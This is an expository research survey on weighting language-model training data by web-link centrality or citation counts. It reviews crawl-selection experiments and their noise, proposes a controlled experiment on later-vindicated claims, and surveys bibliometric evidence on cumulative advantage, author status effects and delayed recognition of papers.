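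Yu, Liu and Xiong (2025), in *Craw4LLM*, tested ways of selecting pages during the crawl by simulating crawlers on a collection of 900 million English pages from a commercial search engine. Each crawler started from 10,000 random addresses and fetched 20 million pages. One always fetched the known pages with the most incoming links, another chose at random, and a third chose the pages that DCLM's classifier scored highest. Yu and colleagues trained a 411-million-parameter model on each crawler's pages and compared it with one trained on an ideal selection, sampled from the top tenth of the whole collection by classifier score.

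The link-led crawl reached 69.5% of the ideal policy's performance, compared with 78.1% for the random crawl and 95.3% for the classifier-led one. When the link-led and random crawlers fetched twice as many pages and kept the half with the better classifier scores, they reached 83.3% and 87.7%. The extra fetching and filtering roughly halved the gap between the two.

Language explains part of the mismatch between links and classifier scores in Ostendorff's data, but it can't explain the gap in this simulation because all its pages were in English. The simulation also ranked individual pages by their incoming links, whereas Common Crawl ranks whole domains.

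Links can still carry information about credibility. *CrediBench* (2025) reports that a neural network could predict a site's credibility rating from the pattern of links around it, and that links more than one step away were important to the prediction. A single centrality score discards most of that pattern, because it records how well connected a site is but very little about which sites it is linked with.

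### How much of the difference is noise?

Two training runs with the same data give slightly different models, because the starting parameters and the order of documents vary. For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 corpora with three random seeds each. At one billion parameters, the standard deviation between runs reached 2 percentage points on most tasks for some corpora. Badoni and colleagues report no repeat runs or error bars, so the variation between their runs has to be estimated from the *DataDecide* figure.

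If each task varies between runs with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the tasks vary independently, the gap between two single runs averaged over $n$ tasks has standard deviation

$$\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$$

With $\sigma = 2$, this standard deviation is about 0.6 points for all 23 tasks and 1.2 points for the six knowledge tasks. The 0.2-point difference between PageRank-style and random selection is far too small to interpret. The 1.2-point advantage of peripheral hosts on knowledge tasks is about one standard deviation, so it could easily have arisen by chance. Nearly half of that advantage comes from logic puzzles from the American law-school admission test, which the benchmark counts as a knowledge task.

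The half-and-half mixture's gain of 1.6 points looks more reliable, at more than two and a half standard deviations. That would normally be evidence of a real effect, but the mixture was the best of ten recipes that used only these two measures, and choosing the best recipe after the test exaggerates its gain.

Three tasks account for more than half of the gain: common-sense questions, closing brackets in the right order, and the same logic puzzles. The average gain on the other twenty is 0.8 points. Scores on the common-sense task are especially erratic. The recipes based on links alone ranged from 20.1% to 34.2%, where guessing would score 20%, and the small model trained on random documents beat the large one.

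At the smaller size, the same mixture did worse than random selection, with 31.5% against 32.5%. Badoni and colleagues report that the gain from the best mixture grows from 0.1 points at the smaller size to 1.6 at the larger, and they suggest it may grow further in bigger models. Noise could produce the same pattern, and two sizes are too few to rule that out.

They also point out that all 18 recipes that combined centrality with the quality classifier beat the classifier alone. But all 18 comparisons use the same run as their baseline. That run scored close to guessing on two tasks, which account for over 60% of the best recipe's lead.

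It is still reasonable to use small models to look for large effects. *DataComp-LM* compared ten ways of preparing data and found that scores at 1.4 billion parameters correlated at 0.956 with scores at 6.9 billion. Magnusson and colleagues found that results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two corpora would do better at one billion about 80% of the time. *Signal and Noise* (2025), which covers 465 models and 30 benchmarks, found that such rankings are more likely to hold when the spread between models is large compared with how much a score fluctuates during training. The scores for the four selections made from a single end of the betweenness or Katz ranking span only 1.3 points, so their order could easily change at a larger size.

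None of the three groups showed that favouring well-linked text improves a model on average. This is the most dependable finding, because the groups used different corpora and measures of connectedness.

### Why these scores say nothing about correct novelties

Every benchmark in these experiments grades answers against established claims. In 1984, someone grading a medical exam would have marked "a bacterium" wrong as the main cause of ulcers. A model could lose all the correct new claims in its corpus and keep its score, or raise its score by learning to repeat accepted answers more firmly. The experiments show how link weighting affects knowledge that people already agree on, so they can't rule out lock-in or provide evidence of it.

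The models also show little knowledge of academic subjects. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, the larger models in the main comparison scored between 23.7% and 25.4%, about what guessing would give. They would be poor subjects for studying disputed science even if a suitable test existed.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would be to train matched models on text from before a past date, with and without citation weighting, and ask them about claims that scientists later settled. With a cutoff at the end of 2015, for example, the first model would be trained with every paper weighted equally. The second would be trained with more weight on papers with more citations, keeping the total number of tokens the same. The third would use the same paper weights as the second but shuffle them among papers from the same field and year, because repeating some documents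 affects a model regardless of which ones are repeated. Each version would need several runs with different seeds.

The citation counts have to be from 2015. A paper that later trials vindicated has many citations today, so current counts would leak the outcome into the training data.

The test needs heterodox claims that were later vindicated and heterodox claims that were later refuted, matched by field, age and citations at the cutoff. For each claim $c$, let $\ell(c)$ be the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the claim divided by the probability it gives to the established rival. The effect of citation weighting on the set $V$ of vindicated claims is

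$$\Delta_V = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{c \in V}\bigl[\ell_{\text{cited}}(c) - \ell_{\text{equal}}(c)\bigr]$$

and $\Delta_R$ is the same quantity for the refuted claims. A negative $\Delta_V$ means that weighting suppresses correct novelties. Comparing it with $\Delta_R$ shows whether the weighting also separates truth from error. If weighting cut the probability of a typical vindicated claim from 40% to 30%, and that of a typical refuted claim from 40% to 15%, it would do some harm and more good. If both fell to 30%, it would merely make the model more conventional.

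The choice of measure can create a false result. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes models trained on mathematics problems that appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. If wrong answers take many forms, a model that only copies frequencies will rate the correct answer above each wrong one, and so will seem to favor correct answers. The paper corrects for this by comparing the correct answer with all the wrong ones combined. By that measure, the larger models gave the correct answer about 5 points more than its share of the data when errors were generated one way, and 7 points less when the errors followed a rule the models could learn. Established mistakes somewhat resemble the second case, because people repeat them in a consistent form.

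The results also depend on when in training the models are tested. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested models on surprising facts, such as a day on Mercury being longer than its year, and found that during training they alternate between favoring what is true and what sounds true. A researcher who tests only the final version of each model could mistake one of these swings for an effect of the weighting.

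Much of the material for such a test already exists. *SciTBERT* (2026) provides a separate model for each year from 2013 to 2025, trained from scratch on papers, patents and web text from no later than that year. These models fill in missing words rather than write text, but they can be used to compare how likely "bacteria" and "stress" are in a sentence about ulcers. They have no counterparts trained on the same text weighted by citations. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) includes 395 medical reversals, in which a later trial overturned an accepted belief. These could provide some of the established claims that proved false, though a researcher would still have to find out whether anyone had disputed each one before the cutoff.

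Computing time is a minor obstacle. The larger WebGraphMix models each took about 90 hours to train on four Nvidia H100 processors, so training three versions with three seeds each would take about 3,240 processor-hours.

### Studies that come close

Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, predicted future discoveries from earlier papers, with and without information about where human experts were working. Adding this information improved predictions by up to 400%, with the largest gains where the literature was sparse. They could also tune the system to avoid areas where experts were working and propose "alien" hypotheses that scientists were unlikely to reach soon. The comparison shows that scientists' attention helps predict what they will find next, but not what a model loses when that attention determines its training data.

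*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses citations directly to teach a model which papers to prefer. Its training data consist of 720,341 pairs of papers from the same subfield and a similar period, with the more cited paper in each pair labelled as the better one. The citation counts must differ by at least eight and by at least 30% of the higher count, so a pair with 30 and 20 citations qualifies and a pair with 100 and 75 does not. Matching by field and date removes some unfair comparisons, but a correct paper that its field ignored is still labelled as the worse of its pair.

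Other researchers have trained models only on old text, without weighting it by citations. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931. *GPT-1905* was trained on books and newspapers that predate special relativity. Such models could show whether a system without hindsight rates an idea that was later accepted as at all plausible, but old books and newspapers lack citation records comparable to those of modern papers.

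The builders of these models have also learned how easily later knowledge slips in. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests for this with 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025, since a model that can recall an event from after its cutoff must have been trained on later text. A simpler check is whether the model gets worse at predicting accounts of later years. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which concerns a model of classical Chinese, warns that this decline doesn't identify the cutoff, because other models trained on older text show it too.

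Tests show that current models lag behind changes in medical knowledge, but they haven't isolated the cause. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) used 512 medical questions whose answers had changed over the years, and eight models did better when graded against the older answers. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) found that models kept outdated content in 10.7% of cases where a revision changed the strength or certainty of a recommendation, but in 3.0% of cases where it added something new. Credibility weighting could contribute to the lag, but so could the greater volume of older text, and only matched training runs would separate the two.

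Even the full experiment would probably underestimate the loss, because researchers can list the claims that specialists eventually accepted but not the true claims that everyone went on ignoring.

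## How much of a citation count comes from earlier citations rather than merit?

Citations aren't fully separate judgements that a paper is good, because authors find papers in other people's reference lists and notice famous names. Where this feedback is strong, two equally good papers can end up with very different citation counts. A developer who gives more weight to much-cited papers treats each citation as a separate judgement, and would pass this accidental difference on to the model.

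### Credit for the famous

In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert Merton drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates in the United States. The laureates said repeatedly that eminent scientists got too much credit, and unknown ones too little, for comparable work. This happened mostly when people of unequal fame wrote a paper together or made the same discovery independently. One physicist was irritated early in his career when a famous colleague got the credit for something he had also worked out, and later he got credit for other people's ideas.

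Merton named the pattern after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, in which those who have receive more and those who have not lose even what they have. He found the laureates' testimony persuasive because they were describing an advantage of their own, but interviews can't show how large the effect is. He also thought a famous name could help a useful finding get noticed, since one study found that a chemist read only about 0.5% of the articles in chemistry journals.

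Fixed cut-offs exaggerate small differences. The French Academy has forty seats, and Merton lists Descartes, Molière and Proust among the people it left out. A citation threshold for a training corpus would likewise admit some papers and exclude others that are nearly equal.

### A rule for how success breeds success

Merton wrote mainly about authors. Derek de Solla Price, in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976), gave the mathematics for papers. The chance that the next citation goes to paper $i$ is

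$$\Pr(i) = \frac{c_i + k}{\sum_j (c_j + k)}$$

where $c_i$ is the number of citations the paper already has, $k$ is a constant, and the sum covers all papers. Without the constant, an uncited paper could never get its first citation. Price suggested a value near 1, which amounts to counting publication as the first citation. He also dropped the second half of Merton's verse. In his model a paper that nobody cites keeps what it has, because a missing citation is not an event.

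Suppose each new citation goes to one of two equally good papers, A and B, and $k$ is 1. The first is equally likely to go to either. If A gets it, the scores in the formula are 2 and 1, so A has a two-thirds chance of getting the next one. If A gets that too, its chance rises to three-quarters. After ten citations, every split from 10–0 to 0–10 is equally likely, so lopsided results are common. A larger $k$ reduces the effect of earlier citations.

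| How each new citation is assigned | Chance that one paper gets at least 8 of the first 10 |
|---|---|
| Coin toss, no feedback | 11% |
| Price's rule, $k = 10$ | 19% |
| Price's rule, $k = 1$ | 55% |

With $k = 1$, a paper that leads by 80 citations to 20 has a 79% chance of getting the next citation, so the split tends to stay near 80 to 20 instead of evening out over time.

Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert arrived at much the same rule in *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks* (1999) and called it preferential attachment. Their examples included links between web pages, so the argument also applies to the link scores that guide web crawlers. They showed that growth alone does not produce a few enormous hubs, because very high link counts are far rarer when newcomers link to existing members at random.

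In a model where all papers are equally good and each new one cites the same number of earlier ones, the top 1% of papers end up with about a fifth of all citations, and the bottom half with less than a tenth. Only luck and an early start separate them. Very unequal citation counts therefore don't prove that papers differ greatly in merit. They don't rule it out either, because papers of very unequal merit could produce a similar pattern even if nobody looked at citation counts.

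### Adding age and fitness

Under Price's rule alone, old papers would go on collecting citations indefinitely. Dashun Wang, Chaoming Song and Barabási added ageing and differences between papers in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact* (2013), which they tested mainly on physics papers. In their model, a paper gains citations at the rate

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \lambda\,P(t)\,(c + m)$$

Here $c$ is the paper's current count and $m$ is a constant of about 30, the typical length of a reference list. $P(t)$ describes ageing: it rises after publication, peaks and fades, and its total over all years is 1. The remaining term, $\lambda$, is the paper's fitness, which measures how readily it attracts citations compared with its competitors. Solving the equation gives a lifetime total of

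$$c_\infty = m\,(e^{\lambda} - 1)$$

If the model is right, the constant part of the rate contributes $\lambda m$ citations over the paper's life, and the rest come from citations the paper already had.

| Fitness $\lambda$ | Lifetime citations | From the constant | Share from earlier citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 30 | 42% |
| 2 | 192 | 60 | 69% |
| 3 | 573 | 90 | 84% |

Feedback from earlier citations accounts for most of a famous paper's citation count, but much less of an ordinary paper's. It also magnifies differences in fitness, since tripling a paper's fitness multiplies its citations by eleven. A developer who treats citation counts as proportional to merit would greatly overrate the most cited papers.

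But a citation that results from an earlier one can still reflect merit, because someone may find a paper in a reference list, read it carefully and decide that it deserves another citation. In the model, fitness multiplies both parts of the citation rate, so there is no unique way to divide a paper's citations between merit and feedback.

Fitness also isn't strictly a measure of merit. Wang, Song and Barabási infer it from a paper's own citation history and interpret it as the community's response to the work, not its intrinsic value. It therefore also reflects the author's fame, the journal, the size of the field and the fashions of the time. A false claim can have high fitness because many people find it convenient, and so can a dull but useful laboratory method. A correct but unorthodox paper may have low fitness because specialists don't believe it.

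The model's accuracy is disputed. Jian Wang, Yajun Mei and Diana Hicks replied in 2014 that it predicted later citations less accurately than a paper's early citation count did. It also allows only one rise and fall in a paper's citations, which fits badly with papers that are ignored for decades before researchers start citing them.

### Changing an author's status without changing the paper

A curve fitted to citations can't separate status from quality, because good scientists tend to become famous. In *Matthew*, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012) separated the two by studying papers published before their authors were appointed investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a foundation that funds biomedical research. The appointment brings status and money, but neither can improve a paper that is already published.

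They compared each paper with one by a scientist who had won an early-career prize but not this appointment. The two papers came from the same journal and year, had about the same number of authors, and had gathered citations at nearly the same pace until the appointment. They found matches for 3,636 papers, about half of those the new investigators had published before being appointed. They excluded authors' citations of their own work.

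Papers published in the year before the appointment received 92 citations over the next ten years, compared with 68 for their counterparts, a 35% gain that is enough to move a paper from the 72nd to the 81st percentile. Neither papers published two years before nor those published three or more years before showed a visible gain as a group. MIT News, describing the version published in 2014, reports an average increase of 12% for all the earlier papers. The 2012 version gives 12% for a looser comparison of papers written after the appointment. Pairing papers from the same journal in that comparison removed more than a third of the apparent status effect, which shows how easily the effect of better work can be mistaken for the effect of fame.

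The average effect of an author's status on citations was modest, but it was larger where readers had less other information to judge a paper by. It was about twice as large in less prestigious journals, and it was concentrated in papers on new topics and papers that drew on distant fields. Often few people can judge a correct new claim, so the author's status makes more difference to how many cite it.

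The study probably understates the gap between famous and obscure scientists. The comparison scientists had all won prizes, so the appointment moved someone from high status to slightly higher status. The study also matched papers by their existing citations, so it tested the effect of the author's reputation, not of a paper's own citation count.

Azoulay and colleagues also describe a natural experiment by Simcoe and Waguespack, who studied proposals for internet standards. Announcements of the proposals sometimes shortened the author list to "et al.", which hid some names at random. Proposals lost more downloads when a hidden name belonged to a high-status author than when it belonged to a low-status one.

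### Running the same market eight times

Nobody can rerun the history of science to see whether the same papers become famous, but Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran a similar test with music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They put 48 songs by unknown bands on a website, where 14,341 visitors could listen to, rate and download them. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

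The researchers ran the experiment twice, with about 700 people in each world and 1,400 in the group without download counts. In the first run, each visitor saw the songs in a random order. In the second, the most downloaded songs came first, and a visitor had almost a 50% chance of listening to the most popular song at that moment and about a 5% chance of listening to a song in the middle of the ranking.

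Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, measure the resulting inequality with Gini coefficients, which run from 0 when all songs are equally successful to 1 when one song has all the success. In the ranked version, the coefficient was 0.19 among people who chose independently and between 0.45 and 0.56 in the eight worlds. If the independent figure reflects the songs' own appeal, social influence accounts for about 60% of the inequality in a typical world. In a third experiment, with older and more international visitors, the independent figure was 0.27 and the worlds were about as unequal as before, so social influence accounted for closer to half. These shares are rough because Gini coefficients aren't strictly additive.

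Different songs won in different worlds. Watts, quoted in the blog post *Popularity Is Random*, says that one song ranked 26th in the independent group came first in one world and 40th in another. A song in the independent top five had only a 50% chance of finishing in a world's top five. The best songs still rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere.

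Salganik and Watts then tested whether false popularity could become real. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), they secretly reversed the ranking for some of 12,207 participants, so that the least popular songs appeared most popular. Most songs went on to earn the popularity the false ranking gave them, but the very best songs eventually recovered. This is evidence against a simple version of lock-in, at least in a market where anyone can listen to any song within minutes.

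A later analysis by researchers at the MIT Media Lab measured a song's quality by how likely people were to download it once they had heard it, and found that this likelihood held steady across the worlds. Popularity mainly changed which songs people tried. In the second run, 40% of listens led to a download in the worlds that showed download counts, compared with 38% in the independent group. Visitors in the third experiment each listened to about twice as many songs, and success was more predictable, probably because fewer good songs went unheard. If citations work similarly, the main harm is that some good papers go unread.

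Downloading songs is only loosely comparable to citing papers. A download is free and private, whereas a researcher who cites a bad paper may have to defend the choice. But nobody can sample a year's papers as easily as 48 songs, and Salganik and colleagues measured how popular songs were with listeners, which has no equivalent of a scientific claim being true.

### When a field publishes too much to read

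Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers published from 1960 to 2014, in 241 subjects. They found that citations were more concentrated in fields that published more papers per year. Electrical and electronic engineering shows the pattern:

| Papers published per year | Citations to the top 0.1% | Citations to the top 1% | Citations to the bottom half |
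|---|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | Just above 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | Just above 20% |

The least-cited half of papers lost most of its share of citations before the field reached 50,000 papers a year, and papers in the middle gained most of what it lost. After that, the most-cited papers gained share from those in the middle.

The leading papers were also harder to displace in larger fields. Chu and Evans compared the ranking of each field's 50 most-cited papers with their ranking a year later. The predicted correlation between the two rankings was 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields with 100,000. In the largest fields, the top 1% of papers received as many citations each year as the year before, while papers just below them received about 17% fewer.

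Chu and Evans offer two explanations. Overloaded readers and reviewers may make sense of new work by relating it to well-known papers, which pushes authors to cite those papers. New ideas may also arrive so fast that none gets enough attention to spread. If the first explanation is right, software that helps authors choose references could either relieve the overload or concentrate citations further.

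Price's rule fits poorly with how quickly papers rose in the largest fields. Papers that reached the top 0.1% there typically did so in less than a year, whereas those in small fields typically took about nine years, as gradual accumulation would predict. Something other than a slow build-up of citations must have caused the faster rise, perhaps immediately obvious merit, a famous author or a prominent journal.

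Fields tend to grow as they age, and an older field may simply have settled on its most useful papers. Chu and Evans can't rule this out directly. When they adjusted for calendar year and differences between subjects, a tenfold increase in papers raised the year-to-year correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. The raw figures imply a rise of about 0.25, so more than half of the apparent effect of size disappears after the adjustment. They also followed individual authors in electrical engineering and found that the same author was about 2 percentage points more likely to cite a top-1% paper when the field was ten times larger. This is evidence that overload changes behaviour, but the effect is much smaller than the eight-point rise in the table.

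Some of the stability may also be statistical. A paper that averages 4 citations a year will often get 2 or 6, so rankings in a small field reshuffle by chance. One that averages 400 will usually get between 380 and 420, so its rank will change less even if nobody copies citations from earlier papers. Axios' *New ideas are struggling to emerge from the sea of science* (2021) reports other explanations for slower progress, including that researchers have already made the easiest discoveries and that newcomers have more to learn. Either explanation could leave old papers at the top on merit.

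A field can change even if its most-cited papers stay the same. The same paper has been the most cited in molecular biology every year since 1982, though the field has changed enormously. The paper describes a way of measuring protein. People cite it because they use the method, and its citation count is little help in judging which current claims in the field are true.

### Dividing the credit

No study has measured how much of real citation counts comes from earlier citations and how much from merit, and the available estimates measure different things. Social influence produced roughly half or more of the inequality among songs. A rise in the author's status increased a paper's citations by 12% on average, and by 35% for recent papers. The fitness model attributes 42% of a moderately cited paper's count and 84% of a famous paper's count to earlier citations, but it assumes that earlier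 citations attract new ones and doesn't test this.

Feedback from earlier citations probably explains a large part of the gap between famous papers and good ones. A paper with 1,000 citations is unlikely to be twice as good as one with 500. The estimates give less reason to dismiss the difference between 100 citations and none, though even that may come from exposure, since people have to find a paper before they can judge it.

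All these estimates define merit as appeal to the people choosing. A paper making a correct new claim that specialists reject therefore starts with low merit, and feedback from earlier citations puts it further behind. Removing that feedback would narrow the gap, but the paper would still rank below its rivals until specialists changed their minds.

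## How often is good work recognised late, and how late?

Researchers sometimes ignore a paper for years before they decide it is important. Papers that get almost no citations for a long time and then become famous are rare, making up between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 1,000 papers, depending on the definition. Shorter delays are common among papers that combine ideas in new ways, which take roughly four to nine years to overtake conventional ones in citations. A developer who weighted papers by their early citations would underrate them, though only modestly on average.

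### Early searches for neglected papers

Eugene Garfield, who founded the Science Citation Index, wrote about delayed recognition from 1970 onwards and asked readers of his magazine to send him examples. *Forsaking your own* (Mir and Ausloos, 2025) describes the rule he settled on in 1990. A paper qualified as a case of delayed recognition if it had no more than 10 citations at age ten and ten times as many at age twenty. *More Delayed Recognition. Part 2* (Garfield, 1990) lists six possible cases, including work on the scanning electron microscope and on inhibin, a hormone that affects fertility.

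A list of cases can't show how common late recognition is, so Glänzel, Schlemmer and Thijs, in *Better Late Than Never?* (2003), followed all of the roughly 450,000 papers in the 1980 edition of Garfield's index until 2000. They counted a paper as neglected if it had at most one citation in its first three years, and as highly cited later if it had at least 50 citations and at least ten times the average for its journal. Sixty papers met both conditions, or 1.3 in 10,000. When they extended the period of neglect to five years and allowed up to two citations, 16 papers remained.

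Papers that went uncited at first rarely became highly cited later. About 25% of all the papers collected more than 15 citations by 2000, but only 0.3% of those with no citations in their first five years did. Garfield, who had named the phenomenon of delayed recognition, later became sceptical of it. In *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, Glänzel and Garfield (2004) concluded that nearly all significant research gets plenty of citations within three to five years.

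The same year brought the name that stuck. Van Raan (2004), in *Sleeping Beauties in science*, used "sleeping beauty" for a paper that goes unnoticed for a long time and then suddenly attracts a lot of attention. Of about a million papers from 1988, 48 had at most 10 citations in their first ten years and more than 20 in the next four. Another 311 had between 11 and 20 citations in the first ten years and then the same sort of rise. From many such counts, van Raan derived a formula for the number of sleeping beauties:

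$$N \propto s^{-2.7}\; c_s^{\,2.5}\; c_w^{-6.6}$$

Here $s$ is the length of the neglect in years, $c_s$ is the number of citations during it, and $c_w$ is the number in the four years afterwards. Doubling the required length of neglect reduces the number of qualifying papers by a factor of about 6.5, and doubling the required number of citations afterwards reduces it by a factor of about 97. Estimates of how rare these papers are therefore depend heavily on the thresholds the analyst chooses.

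Van Raan (2015), in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, found 1,035,533 physics papers that averaged at most one citation a year for ten years. Over the next decade, 389 of them averaged at least five citations a year, 41 at least ten, and 7 at least twenty.

### What share of successful papers started slowly?

These rates give late-recognised papers as a share of all published papers or of all neglected ones. Most papers in both groups never became important. For citation weighting, a more useful figure is the share of eventually successful papers that a developer would have missed early on.

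In *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019), van Raan and Winnink searched 7.2 million medical papers for those that averaged at most one citation a year for their first five years and then at least five a year for the next five. About 1 in 800 of the papers that started this slowly went on to reach the higher rate. Of the 343 published in 2000 that did, about 57% were among the most-cited tenth of that year's medical papers by 2018. That is about 195 of the 29,000 papers in that tenth, so roughly 1 in 150 of these highly cited papers had started that slowly.

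This is still a small share, and longer neglect is rarer. Among medical papers from 1988 to 1992, 970 were recognised after five years of neglect and 100 after ten. The number was 57 after fifteen years and almost the same, 56, after twenty.

### The beauty coefficient

Every count so far relies on thresholds that somebody chose. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, replaced them with a score that any paper can have. On a graph of a paper's citations per year, draw a straight line from the year of publication to the year in which citations peaked. The score, called the beauty coefficient, adds up how far the real history falls below that line:

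$$B = \sum_{t=0}^{t_m} \frac{\ell_t - c_t}{\max\{1, c_t\}}, \qquad \ell_t = c_0 + \frac{c_{t_m} - c_0}{t_m}\,t$$

Here $c_t$ is the number of citations at age $t$, $t_m$ is the age at the peak, and $\ell_t$ is the height of the line. Dividing by $c_t$ makes early citations count against a paper, and the 1 in the denominator avoids dividing by zero.

Suppose a paper gets no citations at ages 0 to 9 and 20 at age 10, its peak. The line rises by 2 a year, so the gap between the line and the paper's citations grows from 0 at publication to 2 at age 1 and 18 at age 9, then closes at age 10. The gaps add up to a score of 90. If citations had grown steadily to the same peak, they would have followed the line and the score would be 0.

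| Citation history | $B$ |
|---|---|
| None at ages 0–9, then 20 at age 10 | 90 |
| One a year at ages 0–9, then 20 | 85.5 |
| Two a year at ages 0–9, then 20 | 40.5 |
| None at ages 0–9, then 8 at age 10 | 36 |
| None at ages 0–19, then 20 at age 20 | 190 |
| Steady growth from 0 to 20 at age 10 | 0 |

Ke and colleagues calculated the score for 22,379,244 papers with at least one citation, from more than a century of natural and social science. They found that the scores form a continuum, with no gap between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. Scores ranged from slightly negative, for papers that succeeded at once, to 11,600, for a 1906 paper on adsorption. A score of about 33 put a paper in the top 1%, and about 90.5 put it in the top 0.1%. The paper in the worked example would just miss the top 0.1%, and the one that peaks at 8 citations would be in the top 1%.

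Ke and colleagues' conclusion that sleeping beauties are not exceptional is compatible with Glänzel and Garfield's results, although the two appear to conflict. A paper that goes from no citations to 8 a year has a real delay, and hundreds of thousands of papers have done something comparable, but few of them would meet a rule that requires 50 citations and ten times the journal's average. Van Raan's formula had already implied a continuum. The disagreement is over how much later success makes a case worth worrying about, and the answer may be different for a training corpus than for a grant committee.

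Whether a paper counts as recognised late can depend on the rule used. Other researchers cited Garfield's first paper on delayed recognition, from 1980, only 10 times in its first 25 years, then 20 times from 2007 to 2010, after van Raan had revived the subject under the name "sleeping beauties". Mir and Ausloos count the paper as a sleeping beauty by van Raan's criteria, but it fails Garfield's own test, partly because he cited it so often himself.

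### Why simple models of citation fail

Burrell (2005), in *Are "sleeping beauties" to be expected?*, pointed out that if citation is a random process, some long-neglected papers will suddenly gain many citations by chance, whatever their worth. Ke and colleagues tested two simple versions of this idea on 384,649 papers from the journals of the American Physical Society.

One simulation swapped citations between papers at random, keeping each paper's total the same and never letting a paper cite a later one. The highest beauty coefficient was 30, compared with 1,722 in the real data. Random swapping doesn't reproduce such high values because the literature keeps growing. Each year more papers compete for every citation, so under random assignment a paper gets most of its citations early. The simulation also kept the real growth in the number of citing papers, so that growth can't explain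 the extreme cases either.

The other simulation used preferential attachment, in the form of Price's rule with $k = 1$. An uncited paper then keeps a score of 1 while the total score of its competitors grows. If that total doubles in ten years, the paper's chance of getting the next citation halves. Papers that rise under this rule do so gradually, and nothing in it can suddenly improve a paper's chances after decades of neglect. The simulated coefficients again covered a much smaller range than the real ones.

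Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the extreme cases in physics. It could explain mild ones, since reshuffling alone produced scores of up to 30. Ke and colleagues did not run the simulations on their larger dataset.

### Pearson in 1901, Einstein in 1935

Papers seem to gain late recognition when researchers in another field find a use for them. Among the 1,000 papers with the highest coefficients, about 80% received at least three-quarters of their citations from outside their own subject.

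A paper's citation count measures attention to one document, and the claim in it may have spread through others. In 1901 the statistician Karl Pearson published a method for finding the line or plane closest to a cloud of points. It is the basis of principal component analysis, which reduces data with many variables to a few. Ke and colleagues calculate that citations to the paper took off in 2002, and they give it a coefficient of 3,978. But Harold Hotelling had developed the method again in 1933, and generations of students learned it from textbooks. A model trained on text from 1990 could have learned principal component analysis without Pearson's paper.

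In 1935 Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued that quantum mechanics gives an incomplete description of reality. Their paper has a coefficient of 2,258, and its citations began to rise sharply in 1994. Einstein was already the most famous physicist in the world in 1935, so an author's fame, which usually attracts citations, does not guarantee prompt attention if few people are working on the question.

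This is the only one of the fifteen papers with the highest coefficients that openly challenges an accepted theory. The others mostly describe methods, formulas and materials. A typical one is a 1958 recipe for making graphite oxide, whose citations rose sharply in 2007, after physicists had isolated graphene and chemists wanted ways to produce it. Van Raan likewise found that more than half of the sleeping beauties in physics, chemistry and engineering were application-oriented. This work was recognised late because specialists had no use for it at first, not because they had rejected it.

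The best-known examples of late recognition are therefore weak evidence that citation weighting suppresses unorthodox claims, and better evidence that it would remove useful knowledge before anyone has found a use for it.

### Novel papers and the citation window

Most papers that a developer might underrate are much less extreme cases than Pearson's. *Bias against Novelty in Science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2016; published in *Research Policy* in 2017) looked for a milder delay by following citations to 1,056,936 papers from 2001, in all disciplines, for 14 years.

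They measured novelty by the journals in a paper's reference list. If a paper cites two journals that no earlier paper had cited together, it has made a new pairing. The pairing counts for more if the two journals have little in common:

$$\text{Novelty} = \sum_{\text{new pairs }(i,j)} \bigl(1 - \cos_{ij}\bigr)$$

The similarity $\cos_{ij}$ is close to 1 if other papers tend to cite journals $i$ and $j$ alongside the same third journals, and close to 0 if they don't. A new pairing of two cardiology journals might add 0.1 to the score, while pairing a cardiology journal with a geology journal for the first time might add 0.9.

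Only 11% of the papers made any new pairing, as Wang and colleagues explain in an article for VoxEU, a website on economic research. More than half of those made just one. The researchers called a paper highly novel if its score was in the top 1% of its field, and moderately novel if its score was above zero but below the top 1%. Their comparisons adjusted for field, the number of authors and references, and international collaboration.

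Highly novel papers had 40% higher odds than conventional papers of being among the most-cited 1% of their field and year. If a conventional paper has a 1% chance, a highly novel one has about a 1.4% chance, so nearly all highly novel papers still don't reach the top 1%. Their citation counts were also 15% more dispersed, which fits the idea that novel research is risky. Their odds of being cited by a top-1% paper were 26% higher than those of conventional papers with the same number of citations.

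Early citation counts gave different results. The table compares a novel paper's chance of being in the top 1% with a conventional paper's, by citation window.

| Years of citations counted | Highly novel papers | Moderately novel papers |
|---|---|---|
| Up to three | Lower | Lower |
| Four | Higher | Lower |
| Five to eight | Higher | No clear advantage |
| Nine or more | Higher | Higher |

*Dynamic disruption index across citation and cited references windows* (2025) reports that the usual advice is to count citations for at least three to five years. That is long enough for the advantage of highly novel papers to appear, but too short for the advantage of moderately novel papers, which are far more common.

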